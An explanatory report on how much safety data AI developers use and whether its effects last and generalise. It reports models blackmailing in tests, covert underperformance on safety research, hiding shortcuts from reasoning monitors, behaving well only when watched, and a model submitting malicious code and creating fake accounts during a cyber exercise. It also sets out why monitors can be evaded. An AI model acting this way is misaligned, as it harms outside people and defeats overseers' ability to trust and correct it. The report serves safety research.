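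A simpler explanation may be that the method runs out of corrected failures at a 30% replay share. It tries to draw half of its safety examples from them, but they usually make up less than 10% of the generated data. If they run out, most of the safety examples will be requests the model already refuses. Raising the share while keeping the proportion of corrected failures constant would test this. If the shortage is the problem, a developer who wants to use more replay has to find more failures first.

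With the 10% share, accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral lost nine points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and four on medical questions. The main tests cover only unsafe answers and task accuracy, so they don't measure over-refusal, which generally rose in *DataRx*.

### When added safety data does harm

The BeaverTails column in the table shows why the safety share shouldn't be treated as a measure of protection. *DataRx* reports an even more striking result with a tenth of that share. The researchers fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and added one safety example for every hundred task examples. They measured the percentage of harmful requests that got unsafe answers, averaged over the tasks and three sets of requests.

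| Safety examples added (1%) | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23 | 50.08 | 88.31 |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.70 | 12.29 | 62.43 |
| Aegis, random | 7.50 | 13.77 | 37.77 |
| Aegis, selected | 4.31 | 4.64 | 29.96 |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers, which the researchers attribute to noisy, low-quality examples. On GSM8K, a larger share of BeaverTails data did more damage. Just a few examples from Aegis lowered the rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again, possibly because the model adapted too closely to the kinds of risk in the sample.

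The selected examples are refusals chosen to fill gaps in the model's own behaviour. The method averages the model's internal activity over 100 safe refusals and over 100 unsafe answers. For each candidate example, it then measures how much closer the safe answer is to the refusals than the model's own answer is, and it keeps the candidates with the largest difference. Choosing the longest answers instead worked badly even with the better dataset, raising Llama 3's rate to 53.74%, perhaps because the extra text added tokens without strengthening the refusal.

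The damage also varied with the task. In Llama 3, random BeaverTails examples raised unsafe answers from 16% to 79% when the main task was WinoGrande, but left them at about 14% when it was translation. Giving safety a fixed 1% or 10% of the data at every stage can therefore help at one stage and do harm at another. It makes more sense to try a small sample of safety data with each capability dataset, measure both unsafe answers and over-refusal, and raise the share only if the sample helps.

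### An agent trained for safety, then for helpfulness

All these experiments concern refusing harmful requests in chat. Agents can also do damage while carrying out a legitimate request, and *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that the safe behaviour of avoiding such damage lasted better.

Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the results of the agent's tool calls. In one task, a user asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of the diabetes drug metformin without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 picked 1,500 milligrams twice a day and changed the record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

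Plaut planned to test whether helpfulness training would make models that behaved safely less safe. But the four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, behaved unsafely from the start despite their developers' safety training. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore trained them on safety first and then on helpfulness. For comparison, other copies were trained in the opposite order, on only one of the two, or in a single stage that rewarded both.

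Plaut trained the agents with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response in a pair more likely relative to the worse. To build the pairs, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and had two judge models rate the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Each agent was trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, with three different splits. The test judge was always the one whose ratings had not been used in training.

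Averaged over the four models and both judges, the scores at the stronger of two training settings were:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut measures persistence as the part of the safety gain that remains after the second stage, with helpfulness-only training as the zero point:

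(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

With the figures above, this is (2.24 − 1.48)/(2.39 − 1.48), or about 84%. Helpfulness persisted far less, at 11% on average, when safety training followed helpfulness training.

The 84% figure may not mean that a developer can teach safety just once, because the later helpfulness training was very weak. By itself, that training left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 compared with 2.22 for the untrained models, so it couldn't be expected to erase much safe behaviour. Plaut acknowledges that this could explain the result. He doubts that it does but hasn't ruled it out, and the scores make it a serious possibility.

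How much of the gain lasted also depended on which model was the judge. Essentially all of it lasted when models learned from GPT-5 mini's ratings and Qwen 3 32B judged their test, but about 72% lasted when the judges swapped roles.

The two orders produced nearly the same result, with models much safer than the originals but much less helpful, so changing the order would have made little difference here. Training on both qualities at once didn't give a better balance either, even though the training examples included runs from GPT-5.1, which scored well on both. This may be partly because the combined training had only about a fifth to a quarter as many pairs. A developer with such a model would probably gain more from finding examples that are both safe and helpful than from moving the safety stage.

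### Persistence through reinforcement learning

Anthropic tested whether early alignment work survives RL. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

1. The baseline had only SFT on generic chats and agent tasks, mostly harmless ones such as maths and coding, with a little safety data.
2. The second version first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, then on the same generic data.
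3. The third followed the documents with high-quality SFT data on harmlessness.
4. The fourth followed them with answers to users' questions about the model's values and beliefs.

Kutasov and colleagues then ran RL on tasks that target harmlessness and tested the models throughout the run with honeypot evaluations, questions about the constitution and an automated alignment assessment. The baseline and the versions trained on documents both improved, but the baseline didn't catch up. They conclude that the documents and the RL reinforce each other.

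So safety data in RL doesn't make earlier documents redundant. But this RL was safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the documents' effect would survive a long run of programming tasks. It also had no version with the better SFT data but without the documents, so it can't show whether a developer with good SFT data still needs them. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in RL tasks that reward cheating. Part of the budget therefore has to go into fixing the rewards of the capability tasks.

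OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits included a harsher test of persistence. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models, a baseline and the one whose RL had included 5% safety data, to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The alignment scores of the model trained with safety data fell less than the baseline's and remained higher.

The trait-trained model's smaller fall matters more than its higher final score, because it also started higher. But the baseline was an imperfect comparison, and Jagadeesh and colleagues write that further work is needed to isolate the source of the effect. If the result holds, a 5% share during RL also gives some protection against customers' later fine-tuning. The protection is only partial, so a company that offers fine-tuning would still have to test the resulting models.

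RL can also make a model's behaviour worse. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a model put less effort into safety research than into comparable capabilities research. The gap grew during RL, and OpenAI did not find its exact cause, so it isn't clear what safety data would have prevented it.

### Moving safety data before fine-tuning

Later training may erode safety because refusals are a thin layer on top of a model's other abilities. If so, teaching both together at an earlier stage might help. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They started with about 185,000 prompts, of which 23% were unsafe and the rest were ordinary instructions, maths problems and questions.

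For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document under seven fixed headings, including the goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. For a maths problem, the section on the best way to respond describes how to solve it. For a disguised attempt to steal a password, that section recommends directing the user to legitimate account recovery. The model also wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a larger model filtered the results. The full set contained about 200 million tokens.

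This training reduced the attack success rate from 30.4% to 8.4% in the smallest model, from 34.1% to 6.6% in the middle one and from 25.4% to 4.9% in the largest. Average scores on general tests also rose. In separate runs on the 4-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of unsafe prompts while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Attacks still succeeded often when the data contained no unsafe prompts. When all the prompts were unsafe, no attack succeeded, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability fell. A share of about 25% gave the best balance, far above the 10% or less that worked in the replay experiments.

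The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 9,000 examples, either half or none of which were about safety. They compared their method with two earlier datasets for teaching safety before SFT. One came from *Safety Pretraining*. Tice and colleagues had built the other, a set of documents about well-behaved AIs, for alignment pretraining. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after SFT.

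| Safety data before SFT | 1.7 billion: half / none | 4 billion: half / none | 8 billion: half / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 / 26.3 | 10.8 / 13.6 | 12.6 / 11.6 |
| *Safety Pretraining* data | 12.4 / 37.1 | 7.7 / 17.3 | 5.0 / 15.9 |
| Alignment pretraining documents | 12.3 / 28.0 | 7.3 / 14.5 | 4.6 / 18.0 |
| Safety mid-training | 8.9 / 11.2 | 5.5 / 7.6 | 3.4 / 5.1 |

The mid-trained models lost little safety when SFT contained no safety data. They also lost little safety in RL, where the researchers trained the two smaller models on 5,000 prompts that were either all general or a mix of general and safety prompts. In the 4-billion-parameter model, leaving out the safety prompts and their rewards lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points without mid-training and by 1.4 points with it.

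The two older datasets look much worse. They helped when half of the SFT data was about safety, but when none of it was, the models were no safer than those that had received no early safety data.

That comparison puts alignment pretraining at a disadvantage. Tice and colleagues trained their models from scratch, with such documents making up about 1% of the tokens. They report that the models made fewer misaligned choices, and that this improvement shrank during post-training but didn't disappear. Zhao and colleagues added about 1.3 billion tokens of the documents to models that had already finished pretraining. They also tested whether the models refused harmful requests, although the documents are mainly about how an AI acts when it faces a choice itself. Their result is a reason not to rely on such documents for refusals, but it isn't a fair test of whether they improve an AI's own conduct.

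The test was also easier for the mid-trained models than "no safety data" suggests. In the main comparison, these models wrote their own SFT answers, so the training changed their responses little. Every training example and test also came with instructions describing a "helpful and safe" assistant that considers the consequences of its response, so even training on maths problems repeated part of the safety training.

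Who writes the general data seems to matter. In the 8-billion-parameter model without early safety data, removing the safety half of SFT barely changed the rate of successful attacks when the model had written the answers itself (12.6% against 11.6%). When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them, removing the safety half raised the rate from 10.5% to 20.4%. Having a model write its own answers to capability prompts may therefore be an easy way to preserve safety, although it limits what the model can learn from a stronger one.

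Zhao and colleagues also used the same reasoning data in two ways on the 4-billion-parameter model. Attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time after SFT on this data and 7.5% of the time after mid-training on it. Both runs started from the same base model and differed in method rather than timing, so the result is not strong evidence for early placement. For example, mid-training counts the loss on both the prompt and the response, while SFT counts it only on the response. A developer might get some of the benefit by changing the method without adding a stage.

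The extra mid-training stage is practical for small models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it took nine hours on four GPUs, compared with about an hour and a half for SFT, but writing and filtering the data took another three to five days. The later capability training was also short, at 9,000 examples or 5,000 RL prompts, whereas frontier developers run far longer stages. Baines and colleagues also found that 164 contrary demonstrations were enough to override 190 million tokens of documents.

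Even in these favourable conditions, early training didn't fully replace later safety data. Attacks on the mid-trained models succeeded between a quarter and a half more often when SFT included no safety data than when it did. The experiment didn't test any SFT mixture with between zero and half safety data, so it can't show whether 5% or 10% would have closed the gap.

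## Whether better test results carry over to real use

Almost everything researchers know about the share, variety and persistence of safety data comes from test scores. Those scores are useful only if a model that scores higher also behaves better with real users, in situations that were in neither the training data nor the tests.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic scenarios that resembled its honeypot evaluations, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate of 0%, so the two models look equally safe on this measure. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models.

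This comparison can't show that the honeypot training was to blame, because Anthropic also improved other parts of its safety training for the later models. But in the better-controlled experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, training on honeypot transcripts improved the model's honeypot scores and not its results on the broader alignment assessment. The most likely explanation is that such training fixes the tested behaviour and leaves most other misbehaviour unchanged. Nothing in these results suggests that it makes a model's other behaviour worse.

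### How training on a test weakens it

Anthropic uses its honeypot scenarios to sample what a model might do under pressure. The sample is informative only if a model that would misbehave elsewhere also tends to misbehave in these scenarios.

Suppose 95% of models that behave well in general pass such a test, but only 5% of other models do. A pass multiplies the odds that a model behaves well in general by 19. Now suppose developers train every model on scenarios like the test, so that 99% of the well-behaved models pass, but so do 90% of the others. A pass now multiplies the odds by just 1.1. The scores have improved, but developers can learn much less from a pass about whether a model behaves well in general.

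Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on the cases that matter when the problem is narrow, such as one particular jailbreak, because fixing those cases fixes the problem. But they consider the blackmail scenario a symptom of a much broader problem.

A test can also leak into training less directly. Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the models in most of these experiments, finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data can't have included descriptions of it. The pretraining data for later models may well include them.

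Choosing datasets by their test scores can also make results look better than real behavior. Kutasov and colleagues kept the honeypot tests out of the "difficult advice" data, but they also used those tests to compare many versions of their datasets. If twenty datasets all had a true misalignment rate of 5% and each was tested on 200 scenarios, the best would score about 2.4% on average by chance, and a developer who picked it would think the rate had halved. Selection on this scale can't explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but it could easily explain the difference between datasets that score 1% and 2%.

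### Whether one test can stand in for others

If good conduct came from a single general disposition, a developer could measure it with almost any test. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for one by comparing OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. For each pair of tests, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

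The average correlation was 0.107. In randomly shuffled data, the average fell between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of cases, so the connection is probably real, though weak. Knowing which of two models is less deceptive would usually help little in guessing which one cheats less on programming tasks.

They also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests that explains the most variation between models. It explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. Even the best single "alignment score" would therefore leave more than 70% of the variation unexplained.

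Measurement error may explain some of this weakness. If half of the variation in each test's scores were noise, a true average correlation of about 0.21 would show up as 0.107, but even 0.21 is low. Some groups of tests are much more strongly correlated than the average. Jagadeesh and colleagues' own test of beneficial traits correlated at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy and at 0.84 with a public test of deception. These are the highest of many correlations, so chance has probably inflated them.

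The correlations that exist needn't come from a shared disposition either. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, considers whether a general propensity explains correlated bad behaviour across tasks, but notes that the developer's priorities could also be a common cause. OpenAI's newer models scored better than its older ones on the beneficial traits, and a company that works harder on safety each year will tend to improve many scores together, even if each improvement needed its own training data.

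These figures count more strongly against the claim that alignment is a single trait than against the claim that a small share of safety data can have wide effects. Whatever made one OpenAI model more honest than another may have had nothing to do with whether it cheats, but a training run that rewards honesty and restraint together can still improve both. The health-only run is better evidence on the second claim, because the researchers changed the training and observed the result.

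### Gains on real conversations

In the main beneficial-trait experiment, 16 of the 53 tests used data from real traffic, processed to protect users' privacy. Subtracting their results from the published totals gives the result for the other 37.

| Tests | Number | Trait-trained model did better | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53 | 44 | 9.1 |
| From production traffic | 16 | 14 | 3.6 |
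| All others | 37 | 30 | 11.5 |

The model trained on the traits won about as often on real conversations as on the other tests, which is good evidence that some of the improvement reaches users. But its average gain on real conversations was less than a third as large, so 9.1 points is not a good estimate of how much reaches them.

These results don't establish that two-thirds of the gain is an artefact of artificial tests, because the two groups of tests measure different things and a baseline that already handles ordinary conversations well has less room to improve. Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting each production prompt in the style of a typical benchmark, keeping the underlying problem the same, and comparing the gains. However, OpenAI's earlier training against scheming also produced a smaller improvement in conversations resembling real use of ChatGPT.

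Production data also has a weakness, since it rarely contains opportunities for dangerous behavior. If one conversation in ten million gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, a sample of 100,000 conversations would have only a 1% chance of including one. Developers therefore have to invent most high-stakes scenarios, and these can look artificial.

### Evaluation awareness

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that someone is testing it. Jagadeesh and colleagues consider whether this could explain their results, since the training might have taught the model to spot tests and behave better in them. The production results make this explanation less likely, though the team acknowledges that it remains possible.

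Awareness matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes for tests and in 20% of the cases it takes for real. If it recognises 90% of test scenarios, its measured rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

If it mistakes only 10% of real situations for tests, its rate in similar situations during real use is

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%

If the two underlying rates were equal, awareness of being tested would have no effect on the score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance*. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

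Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. It reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, uses a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.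 Both the 96% and 43% figures can be true because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion.

cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without that, a reader can't correct the other scores. To use the calculation above, one needs both misbehaviour rates, and 43% is neither of them.

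Reading what a model writes isn't a reliable way to detect whether it knows it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

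### Why a model might behave well only when watched

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that ordinary training rewards can produce conditional good conduct. An agent earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays on average when

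G > q·C

where G is the extra reward from breaking it, q is the chance of detection and C is the penalty. More training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers q and makes violations more profitable. Separate alignment training may not help if the agent can distinguish it from task training, because it can then learn to respect the rules in one setting and ignore them in the other.

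Apollo Research published a small example of such reasoning. A model had instructions not to use code for its intermediate calculations. Its reasoning covered whether anyone could tell if it used code, and concluded that it had better obey because its tool calls would be visible. A test that recorded only whether the model followed the instruction would count this as a success.

Baum's abstract argument identifies an incentive but doesn't establish how strongly real training follows it. Still, it is another reason to worry about safety data that looks artificial. More realistic safety examples, and safety rewards within ordinary capability tasks, should make it harder for a model to learn to tell safety training from capability training.

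Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

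Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that is wrong about what is simulated will make the same mistake in real use.

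Newer models did better in this scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety data would need to know which, and the scores alone can't show this.

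### When training hides the evidence

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. Training that puts pressure on the reasoning can affect this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning.

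*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's safety report on a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

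If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 silent and 89 open) would become 126 (about 46 silent and 80 open). A monitor that relied on the model's admissions would record a fall of about 10%, even though shortcuts had become more common and silent ones had quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score had the same problem, since in both cases training acted on what researchers were using as a measure.

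Safety training doesn't have to have this effect. In tests by Jagadeesh and colleagues, training models on beneficial traits didn't make their misbehaviour harder for a monitor to catch. But written reasoning is becoming less dependable for other reasons. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also recognise a test without showing it in its text.

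### What a sound test needs

A sound test contains no scenarios that the model has trained on, or close imitations of them. Removing exact copies from the training data isn't enough. Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on new scenarios with the same structure as the test. A developer should keep whole scenario structures out of training and record which models finished pretraining before the test became public.

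The test should also be distant from the training data in a way the developer specifies. Better still, the developer can report results at several distances, such as with a new topic, then a new interface, then a new role, and finally all three. Sonnet 4.5 would have looked excellent on the tests closest to its training data and noticeably worse on the most distant ones, and a single average would have hidden the difference.

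Realistic tests are harder to build, but developers can measure how much a lack of realism affects the results. They could run each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from real files, emails and tool outputs, and compare the misbehaviour rates. A large difference would mean that the usual test score is a poor guide to real use. A small difference would be reassuring only if the model did not recognise the realistic version as a test, so developers would also have to look for signs that it did, preferably in its internal activity as well as its writing.

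Such tests also have to be large. A model that misbehaves in none of 300 independent scenarios could still misbehave in up to 1% of scenarios of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% does not guarantee safety outside their current tests.

Finally, the test must play no part in choosing the data. Developers need quick feedback while they compare mixtures, so they should use one set of tests for this and keep another sealed until they have settled on a mixture. If they change the data because of a bad result on the sealed test, that test has become part of the development set, and they need a new sealed test for the next model.

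## How AI laboratories budget for safety data

Laboratories disclose different parts of how they choose the training mixture for a released model, and in different units, so outsiders can seldom reconstruct the choice. NVIDIA publishes the number of safety examples in its fine-tuning data. Anthropic has published the size in tokens of datasets from its experiments, and OpenAI has reported that safety data took up 5% of compute in one of its experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed the percentages of compute they use for other safety work, which are easy to mistake for shares of training data.

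### Counting safety examples in released models

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters, lists about 135,000 safety examples for supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA reused about 45,000 English examples from Nemotron 3 Super and translated them into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. It then translated each translation back into English and dropped those whose meaning had changed too much, about 10–15% in each language. It used about 15,000 of the remaining examples in each language.

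The number of examples tripled, but the number of situations stayed the same, because every translated example repeats one from the English set. By these figures, NVIDIA had about 235,000 translations left after filtering but used only 90,000 of them.

It is harder to work out what share of the mixture this was. NVIDIA trained on 204,800 "samples" in the first stage of SFT, and dividing 135,000 by that number would suggest that safety made up 66% of the data. But each of these samples is a packed sequence, in which many examples sit end to end until they fill 294,912 tokens. A second stage used 19,200 sequences of 515,000 tokens. If all the sequences were full, the two stages came to about 70 billion tokens, and the safety share in tokens was

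share = 135,000 · ℓ · e / 70 billion

where ℓ is the average length of a safety example and e is the number of times the model sees each one. With 1,000 tokens per example and a single pass, the share is about 0.2%. With ten passes it is about 2%. To reach 5% in a single pass, the average safety example would have to be about 26,000 tokens long.

Training may well include several passes over the safety data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which covers a smaller model in the same family, explains that the model may go through a small dataset many times and a large one only a few times. Nano's SFT mixture had more than 18 million examples, so a single pass over a safety set of 45,000 would make up only 0.25% of a mixture that size.

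The table puts the Ultra estimate beside two mixtures from earlier sections, for which the developers gave both a safety count and a total.

| Mixture | Safety data | Whole mixture | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, largest mixture in Meta's test (2023) | About 100,000 examples | About 1 million examples | 10% of examples |
| Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, both stages (2026) | 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers | About 294,000 examples | 0.6% of examples |
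| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, both SFT stages (2026) | About 135,000 examples | About 70 billion tokens | About 0.2% of tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per example and one pass |

These rows are not strictly comparable. Meta's Llama 2 figure comes from an experiment that varied the amount of safety data, so it may not match the mixture used for the released model. The Manacá refusals made up about half of the examples in a short final stage, so they had far more influence than 0.6% suggests. The Nemotron figure depends on an assumed length, and neither it nor the Llama 2 figure includes RL.

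NVIDIA used more safety examples than Meta did, so the drop from 10% to 0.2% doesn't necessarily mean that developers now care much less about safety data. Much of the difference comes from the unit of measurement and from the capability data, which now includes long records of agents at work. Nano's SFT run had 13,000 steps, each with 64 sequences of about 256,000 tokens. If the 18 million examples include repeats, that is roughly 12,000 tokens per example, or 40 times the length of a 300-token refusal.

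The number of capability examples has also grown faster than the number of safety examples. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that NVIDIA had 84,864 examples of agents using a command-line terminal for that model, about two for every safety example. Ultra's SFT data had about 370,000 such conversations, close to three for every safety example and eight for every distinct English safety example.

Anthropic describes the content of its safety data in more depth than NVIDIA does, but doesn't disclose what share of its training data that is. The token counts from Kutasov and colleagues are the sizes of experimental datasets. They don't show how much of each kind of safety data went into a production model, or how much capability data accompanied it.

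Even if every laboratory published the share of its training data devoted to safety, developers couldn't simply copy a figure, because the right share seems to depend on the size of the model. Access to the data is more useful, since other researchers can replay it, as they did with OLMo 2.

### How developers arrive at an amount

For each dataset in Nano's SFT mixture, NVIDIA estimated how much data the model needs to perform best at the dataset's task when trained on that dataset alone. It then included roughly that amount. The safety share follows from these amounts, so it falls whenever NVIDIA adds another capability dataset.

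The rule is practical because a team can size its own dataset without waiting for the others. Its weakness is that the effect of safety data depends on what else the model is trained on. In the *DataRx* experiments, the harm from poor safety examples depended heavily on the main task, which testing the safety data alone would not have shown. NVIDIA saw a similar interaction in RL. Training on one kind of task often did lasting damage to performance on others, so NVIDIA trained Nano on all of them at once.

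Anthropic starts from failures. Kutasov and colleagues describe a process that is now standard at the company and that took shape partly through the work on blackmail:

1. Find a problem and propose causes. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed while training was still under way. Besides blackmail, the assessment found that the models had become easier to jailbreak and more willing to follow harmful system prompts.
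2. Run experiments to test the proposed causes. If the team suspects a particular RL environment, for example, it trains one model with that environment and one without it.
3. Try out solutions and judge them on a test that differs from the training data.
4. Apply the best solution in a large training run, and watch for unexpected changes as well as the expected improvement.

The third step takes many attempts. For the honeypot scenarios, the researchers generated responses with eight additions to the system prompt, covering qualities such as honesty, deference and openness about uncertainty, and compared them with responses generated without any addition. They mostly used SFT because it is quicker than RL, and found that the same prompts had similar effects in RL when the rewards were suitable.

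This process can only fix problems that someone has found. It also sets an amount of data for each problem rather than a share of the total. Suppose 5 of a developer's 100 RL environments are about safety. If the number of capability environments doubles and the number of safety environments stays the same, the safety share falls from 5% to 2.6% without anyone deciding to lower it.

Whether the amount of safety data or its share of the training mixture matters more depends on what the data is for. If it is meant to teach the model a concept or bring out a character the model already knows, the amount may matter more, and the model can retain the lesson even in a larger mixture. If it is meant to keep capability training from shifting the model's behavior, the share matters more, because the shift grows with the amount of capability data. The evidence on persistence suggests that safety data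 does some of both, so a developer who doubles the capability data should at least repeat the safety tests.

Anthropic's experiments don't show how much safety data is enough. Misbehaviour was still falling at the largest amounts of honeypot data and documents tested, and the researchers expected more data to lower it further. A laboratory that relied only on these results would keep adding data, so it must set the limit on other grounds.

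### The cost of good answers

Good safety answers are harder to mass-produce than good answers to capability tasks. For Nano, NVIDIA generated 920,000 formal proofs of mathematical statements, which a program could check automatically, and kept 300,000 after further filtering. No program can check a reply to someone in despair in the same way. NVIDIA ran the answers to risky prompts through a content-safety classifier, which can reject a dangerous answer but is less likely to filter out one that is safe but useless.

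A model wrote and reviewed Anthropic's advice data over several rounds, but the dataset is so small that the computing cost is minor for a frontier laboratory. Finding a process that works costs more, because the laboratory has to train and test a separate model on each version of the dataset. Researchers could not have predicted from a token count, for example, how much the final rewrite would matter.

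Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 draft the prompts because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. They expect newer models to be able to combine some of the steps, which should make each example cheaper. If so, the same spending could produce more good answers.

### New environments for reinforcement learning

Developers are quickly adding RL environments, mostly to improve capability. Nano's environments included 121,000 maths problems, 22,000 programming problems and 135,000 multiple-choice questions, all of which a computer can score. Kutasov and colleagues warn that as these mixtures grow and change, laboratories can't assume that their standard safety data will generalise as well as it used to.

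Adding more safety chats would restore safety data's share of the training mix, but would not necessarily cover the relevant risks. A coding agent with access to a company's servers can do damage that doesn't occur in a chat, such as deleting a backup to free up disk space. The developer can write new safety environments for such cases, or add a safety penalty to the capability environment. The second option trains the model to act safely in the same tasks where unsafe shortcuts could otherwise be rewarded. It also makes the safety share hard to define, because a single task now teaches both capability and safety.

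In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would apply its main alignment methods at more stages of RL for its most capable models. These methods include reward models that are better at detecting unsafe behaviour across tasks, and wider training coverage of the harm a model could do to outside systems. The announcement followed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI gave no figure for the amount of safety data before or after the change.

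### Refusals and release dates

Developers also limit safety data because users dislike needless refusals. NVIDIA designed Nano's refusals to keep users engaged, and tried to keep unnecessary mentions of safety policies out of the answers in Super's data. Neither aim requires less safety data, but a developer who can't write refusals that well may prefer to include fewer.

Developers settle this trade-off very differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, gives several models' scores on WildJailbreak, a test that mixes harmful jailbreak attempts with similar but harmless prompts. Higher scores are better in both columns.

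| Model | Score on harmful prompts | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 12.6 | 100.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, version 3.0 | 25.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 47.0 | 94.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, version 3.1 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 99.6 | 5.7 |

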